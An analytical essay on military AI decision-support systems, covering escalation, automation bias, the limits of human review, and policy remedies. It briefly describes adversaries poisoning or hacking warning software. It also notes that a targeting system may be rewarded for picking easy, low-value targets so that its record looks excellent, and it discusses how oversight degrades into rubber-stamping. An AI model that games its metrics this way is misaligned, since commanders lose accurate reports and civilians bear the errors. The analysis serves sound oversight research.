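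No central authority can pause a war in this way, so the article proposes treaties that would require all military AI to scale back attacks when a measure of escalation passed a limit. The measure could include the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. But an aggressor might stay just below the limit or seize what it wanted before the pause began. Each side would also have to trust that the other's software contained this safeguard.

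A state can limit its own responses without a treaty. If one side's responses are 20% stronger than whatever provoked them and the other's are half as strong, each full exchange is 60% as intense as the one before, so the conflict fades. The restrained side would still need to intercept incoming missiles at full strength, so the limit should apply mainly to counterattacks. Breaking Defense reported that experts in a tabletop game run by two American research institutions similarly thought the United States should adopt safety rules for drones and uncrewed ships even if China rejected or broke them.

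This route is most plausible for conventional weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, although machine speed could make people more likely to do so. Software that only gives advice can also speed up an exchange if commanders approve its recommendations within seconds. Yet the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover such software, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

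### Doubt about one's own system

A state that relies on software to warn of an attack may discover in a crisis that someone has tampered with the software. RAND reported that many experts worried that an adversary could hack even a very capable AI, poison its training data or manipulate its inputs. This risks escalation if the state cannot quickly tell whether the system still works, has no adequate replacement, and believes it could lose the ability to respond if it waits.

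The convoy example, with its losses of 20 for dispersing the aircraft and 100 for having them destroyed, shows how this creates pressure to act early. Suppose the chance of attack is 40%, and the system would give warning of 95% of attacks in time to disperse. Leaving out false alarms, waiting for a warning carries a risk of

0.4 × (0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 100) = 9.6

This is less than the loss from dispersing at once, so the observer should wait. Its engineers then find an intruder in the software and think the software may warn of only half of all attacks. The risk of waiting rises to 24, so the observer should disperse immediately, although the convoy has done nothing new. A separate backup that warned of 80% of attacks would lower the risk to 14.4, and the observer could wait again.

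The intrusion may also look like a sign of a coming attack, since an attacker would want to blind the system first. But states also spy on each other's systems in peacetime, so an intruder who wanted only information could frighten the other side into acting early. CSET recommends restraint in operations against AI systems where the risk of escalation is significant. It also recommends safeguards that detect tampering. These work best if engineers use them in quiet periods, because a crisis leaves little time to investigate an intrusion or a false alarm.

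### Could better machines prevent escalation?

Human misjudgement has led to many wars in which software played no part. *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) sets out the case for AI before arguing against it. States regularly overestimate their chances of victory, and revenge, fear and frustration have driven them to war. In 2022, Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. Software, by contrast, has no historical grievances and may be immune to pressure to agree with colleagues. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) adds that better intelligence could make military power more transparent, so that leaders miscalculate less often.

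The argument is convincing where better warning gives people more time. In the earlier crisis example, telephoning first carried a risk of 24, compared with 20 for dispersing the aircraft at once, because half of all attacks would have arrived during the call. If earlier warning reduced that share to a quarter, the risk of calling first would fall to 16. The duty officer should then call first, and a frightened adversary would not see the aircraft disperse.

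Leaders may not use the extra minutes this way, though. CNAS warns that competition could push armed forces to act faster because they fear that their opponents will, even if the faster decisions are worse. Before a crisis begins, governments would therefore need to set a minimum time for checking, at least for decisions where their forces could survive the delay.

The case for automated assessment is weaker when it comes to judging intentions. Renic doubts that past conflicts are comparable enough to guide such judgements, because the meaning of success differs from war to war and can change within one. He fears that software would give leaders false confidence and distract them from moral and political questions. CSET recommends using AI for narrow questions and leaving people to interpret an adversary's intent. That would avoid making a guess look precise by presenting it as a number,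 but people often misjudge intent too. Software could still help by listing harmless explanations for an adversary's actions, including reactions to the observer's own moves, for people to check.

Machines could also check factual claims before anyone acts on them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 intelligence reports contain a serious error, and a program that compares each report with its original sources flags 80% of the faulty reports and 10% of the sound ones. It would miss only ten faulty reports, but people would have to examine the 135 it flagged, 95 of which are sound. If the program uses the same model that wrote the reports, it may also repeat the same misreadings. If it therefore flagged only 20% of the faulty reports, it would miss 40, and readers might trust those 40 more because they had passed a check.

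## Does human review catch the errors?

A program that flags doubtful intelligence reports is useful only if the people who review the flagged reports can tell which ones are wrong. Armed forces rely on the same ability when they promise that a person will approve software's recommendations. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that such approval may not be enough to keep people in control, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

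Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine over contrary evidence. People may act on its wrong advice, or fail to act because it raised no alarm. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's good advice. A reviewer who distrusts everything the software recommends avoids automation bias but also loses its benefit.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose warning software reports that the convoy is starting an attack. To correct a false report, the duty officer needs information the software did not use, time to consult it, the skill to interpret it, the authority to stop the response, and some reason to doubt this report more than the hundreds before it. If each of these five were present in 80% of reviews, independently of the others, all five would be present in only 33%.

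Reviewers may find it hardest to see a reason to doubt a system when conditions are unfamiliar. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. An officer whose system has been right about every convoy for years therefore has the least reason to check it when the significance of a convoy changes.

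Review can also add errors, as it did with most of the bail judges. Let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that she wrongly changes. The error rate after review is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

and review helps only if *e* is greater than w / (c + w). Suppose she corrects half of the errors and spoils 5% of the right answers. Review then reduces errors only if the software is wrong more than about 9% of the time.

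| Conditions | Errors before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2% | 5.9% |
| Unfamiliar, and she still corrects half of the errors | 40% | 23% |
| Unfamiliar, and she corrects only 5% of the errors | 40% | 41% |

An officer's review can greatly improve a bad system's assessments, but the same officer can make a good system's assessments worse. Review can help most in unfamiliar conditions, but only if those conditions do not mislead the officer too. She may recognise a launcher in the snow that the software has missed. She is less likely to notice that a convoy now means something different if her own experience comes from the same ten quiet years as the software's data.

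### Options that never reach the reviewer

Software can also narrow a decision before anyone reviews it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an imagined system that combines intercepted messages, satellite pictures and social media posts, then gives analysts a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system lists those too. People make every formal decision, but they choose from lists that the software drew up. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks calls this a "triage trap".

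If the software ranks 1,000 sites and displays the top 50, a reviewer can remove a wrong site, but she cannot see a missile launcher ranked 400th. The same problem arises in the convoy example if the software offers "strike", "disperse" and "wait" but not a call on the hotline. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that developers may accidentally reward a system for choosing low-value targets that are easy to confirm. The system's record would then look excellent because reviewers would confirm one target after another.

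A headquarters could have staff check a random sample of the 950 sites the software left out. But if the software had wrongly discarded ten of them, a sample of 50 would have only about a 42% chance of including at least one of the ten.

A reviewer may not know about a consideration that is missing from the list. Under British targeting doctrine, according to the War on the Rocks article, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. In the article's hypothetical example, an enemy commander in a crowded district is also secretly discussing a ceasefire. A strike could be lawful and still end the talks. A policy adviser who knows about the talks can object, but governments tell few people about secret talks, so the person reviewing the target may not know about them.

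### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people respond to advice in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in pictures as friendly or enemy by the shape of the wings and tail. Each person judged ten pictures and had 10 or 7 seconds per picture. After most answers, they saw a recommendation described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

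Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The share was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. The researchers conclude that beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know more rely on it more sensibly.

However, changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers on five practice pictures, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many of them had good reason to want help.

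Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. Across all the easier trials with AI advice, whether right or wrong, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. In only the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

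This is encouraging for armed forces, but it does not show that military training made the difference. The cadets were better at the task, getting 77% of practice pictures right compared with 52% for the civilians, although adjusting for this did not remove the gap. The civilians also took the survey three years before the cadets and came from nine countries.

Both groups appeared to reject correct advice in about 45% of trials, and Kahn and colleagues infer that aversion to AI advice is more common than automation bias. That figure probably overstates distrust. The calculation uses about as many trials as there were easier trials with AI advice, so it seems to include trials in which people's first answer was already right and they had nothing to change.

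Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested "under these conditions" (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it would be sensible if the description were true. In a new campaign, though, the testing would have taken place under other conditions, so officers who respond to a good test record could be misled by it more than people who ignore it.

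The participants were also cadets in their early twenties, not serving officers. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and recommend similar studies of non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers. They say earlier research by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow found that some military groups trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about its use and oversight. That research describes attitudes, not how often a tired officer would accept a wrong answer.

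Evidence from real operations is harder to interpret. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a *+972 Magazine* report on Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying members of Hamas. According to the magazine, personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system early in the Gaza war, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of reviewers having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted. If so, more careful reviewers might have changed little, because commanders had already decided how much error to tolerate.

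### Following a wrong answer

In the first experiment of *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 359 people answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Two-thirds of them could choose to consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

People without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with one got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it in slightly more than half of the trials and followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. They were also more confident in their answers overall than people without a chatbot, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

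The 79.8% figure exaggerates the harm, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway, and those who asked the chatbot may have been the least sure of themselves. The drop in average accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. A chatbot that was right half the time would have raised average accuracy slightly, to about 51%. If people kept using it in the same way, it would lower their accuracy only when it was right less than about 36% of the time. Its accuracy could fall that far when conditions change, and people might be slow to notice because using it makes them more confident.

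In a second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit reduced accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%, but it did not measurably increase people's willingness to accept the chatbot's errors. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. More time would therefore help a reviewer think through a problem, but it may not make her more likely to question the machine's answer. When the chatbot was accurate, it was especially useful under the limit, and its regular users got 71.3% of the puzzles right.

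In a third experiment, paying people for right answers and giving them immediate feedback reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A targeting analyst could receive such feedback in training, but a warning officer would seldom get it on real attacks. AI advice may also discourage people from admitting doubt. According to its title, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate.

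Anyone could check the answers to these puzzles with a little arithmetic, and the aircraft in the earlier experiments had fixed features that distinguished friend from enemy. Participants in these experiments did not have to notice that a familiar sign had changed its meaning, as the duty officer would.

### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using a standardised difference, *g*, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. The human-AI teams outperformed people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but did worse than whichever of people or AI performed better alone, by 0.23.

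The teams' results depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. Teams beat both by 0.46 when the people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
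| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. This gives some reason to expect human review to help when new conditions make the software less accurate than the reviewer. But it is only a hypothesis, and an officer facing an unprecedented crisis is in a different position from people who know birds well.

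Comparing the team with "the better of the two" is also a strict test, because a commander must choose between the person and the software before knowing which will do better. Suppose software is right in 90% of familiar cases and 40% of unfamiliar ones, people are right in 75% of both, and a team is right in 85% and 65%. The team is second best for both kinds of case. But if 30% of cases are unfamiliar and nobody can tell which, the team is right 79% of the time overall, compared with 75% for people or software alone.

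Newer AI has not changed the general pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each step, so the exact figures are less certain than the pattern.

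In the 2026 analysis, teams tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that had assigned the parts beforehand, too few for a firm result. In the convoy's case, software could count the trucks and compare their route with past exercises while the officer telephoned the operations room, so that she would add new information rather than a second opinion on the same pictures.

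### What official policies require

Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomy in weapons, requires commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, as Gupta (2026) notes in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*. It does not cover decision-support systems, on the assumption that the decision still rests on a person's judgement. Rosen and Anderson-Samways consider this assumption flawed. The experiments suggest that it needs testing for each system, because people's judgement was often worse after wrong advice than with no advice.

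Gupta also cites an assurance from the head of US Central Command that people will always make the final choice of targets. This gives them authority but does not ensure that they have time or independent information. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a stricter position. It accepts that AI can inform legally required decisions about targets but warns against having people approve its output without scrutiny.

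American policy also encourages wider use of AI. Keating describes the Pentagon's January 2026 AI acceleration strategy as part of an aggressive push to bring AI into surveillance, intelligence and targeting. Around the beginning of October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee the deployment of drones and AI. Wider use creates more recommendations to review, so the number of trained reviewers would have to grow at a similar rate to keep the time spent on each recommendation the same.

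International commitments have similar limits. The United States and China stated jointly in 2024 that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. This rules out a machine that launches by itself, but not one whose warning convinces a president that missiles are on their way. As Keating describes it, the commitment doesn't cover warnings, and Stanislav Petrov's task in 1983 was to judge a warning, not to decide on a launch.

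Other texts mention automation bias directly. Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI by October 2024. It asks states to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. A provisional text from the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025 called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" the bias "as much as possible". Under that wording, a state could claim compliance without measuring how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

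Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend its directive to decision-support systems. Under their proposal, a named person would be accountable for each engagement that involved AI recommendations, and operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. Accountability would give reviewers a stronger motive to object, but repeated review would add much less if every reviewer looked at the same record, as happened with the school in Minab.

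### The case against more review

Review takes time, and the machine sometimes performs better than a person. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 jets taking off from aircraft carriers. A catapult launches the jet while the jet's computer sets the angle of climb. The Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the control stick and watch, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn argues that putting a person "in the loop" can create a false sense of security and add to the burden on people under stress.

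The catapult example shows that human control can make an outcome worse. But a catapult launch follows physical laws, and engineers can study a great many launches. The example corresponds to the 2% row in the earlier table, where review added errors, and is weak evidence about forecasts of what a frightened general will do.

A broader objection is that reviewers may have too little time. The War on the Rocks article calculates that 1,000 strikes in a day, as at the start of the war with Iran, leave about 86 seconds for each decision. It concludes that Western armed forces cannot both keep their present form of oversight and use AI at full speed.

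The figure of 86 seconds per target applies only if one person or team makes every decision in turn. If 50 teams worked in parallel around the clock, each would have 72 minutes per target. Teams could also review most fixed targets before a campaign begins. Time is short when one senior commander has to approve everything or when a target is about to move, but staffing and planning determine much of the shortage. More staff would not add time to assess an incoming missile, so people have to make most of their judgements in advance, by deciding where and when the system may fire without human approval.

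### Which remedies work in unfamiliar conditions?

CSET advises commanders to consider which questions a system can reasonably answer, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how people will work with it. On the last point, CSET treats the person and the machine as one system, including the person's biases and the organisation's temptation to hurry.

Under these criteria, commanders could probably use software to count and classify the trucks in the convoy, if it had been trained on pictures of similar terrain. They could not rely on its estimate of the chance of attack, because there are hardly any past attacks to learn from. The criteria help protect against unfamiliar situations because commanders can rule out unreliable uses beforehand, without waiting for the software to detect that something is new.

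The criteria are less helpful when a permitted use later becomes unreliable. Staff can see snow, for example, but may not realise that a convoy now means something different. CSET recommends that commanders authorise a system for a particular time, place and context. Commanders could also make the authorisation lapse after certain events, such as a new alert on their own side, the arrival of new bombers or a change of opponent. Staff could then use the system again only after someone had checked that the old patterns still held. Some of these interruptions would prove unnecessary, but the rule would not depend on anyone noticing a change in the data.

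*Showing the sources and age of data* would help reviewers spot old records and claims of uncertain origin, such as the chatbot's report on the Chinese ship. It takes little effort and gives the reviewer a specific reason to doubt. It would not reveal a concept shift, because last night's pictures of the convoy are recent and accurate. Staff can also ignore a warning label. A stronger version would stop a target with old imagery from going forward until a named officer gives a reason for the exception.

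Explanations from the software are less certain to help. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they did not significantly affect team performance. In the 2026 meta-analysis, teams with explanations outperformed people working alone by a wider margin than teams without them did, but this comparison doesn't establish that the explanations were the cause. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs make users think critically about an answer and verify it independently. Simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

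*An independent second assessment* works best if the reviewer records her own estimate before seeing the machine's. She then has a view to defend, and any disagreement is visible. In unfamiliar conditions, it matters even more that she uses different evidence from the machine. An analyst who knows about yesterday's alert could question a warning that ten analysts with the same satellite picture as the machine would accept. The headquarters also needs a rule for resolving disagreements, or the more senior or more confident side will tend to win.

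The War on the Rocks article proposes using AI as a "red team" that continually challenges recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This could add options to the list, such as an evacuation or an accident at the base. The article reports no trial of the idea, and a red-team system trained on similar data could make the same mistakes as the first system. The article also notes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

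*Training on system failures* can give reviewers a reason to doubt the system's recommendations. CSET recommends examinations for operators in lethal operations, regular recertification of units and a record of incidents. Exercises could mix deliberately wrong recommendations with right ones. With about 100 such errors, a headquarters could estimate the share its reviewers catch to within roughly 10 percentage points. It could also count how many right answers they change to wrong ones. These two measurements correspond to *c* and *w*, which determine whether review is worthwhile.

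Exercise designers can plant only errors they can imagine, so good results do not guarantee that staff would recognise a failure nobody had thought of. Recertifying a unit with last year's cases would mostly show that it could handle those cases. Exercises would be more informative if their designers sometimes reversed the meaning of a familiar indicator without warning and scored staff on how soon they asked for more information.

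*Limits on use* are the only remedy here that can reduce harm when the software, the reviewer and the trainers have all missed the change. A state could allow commanders to put aircrews on standby in response to a warning, but not to launch a strike. It could also require evidence from a separate source before any irreversible action. If the convoy turns out to be an evacuation, the crews will have been on standby unnecessarily. But if it is an attack, aircraft may be lost that a faster response would have saved, so a commander has to decide in peacetime how much of that loss to accept.
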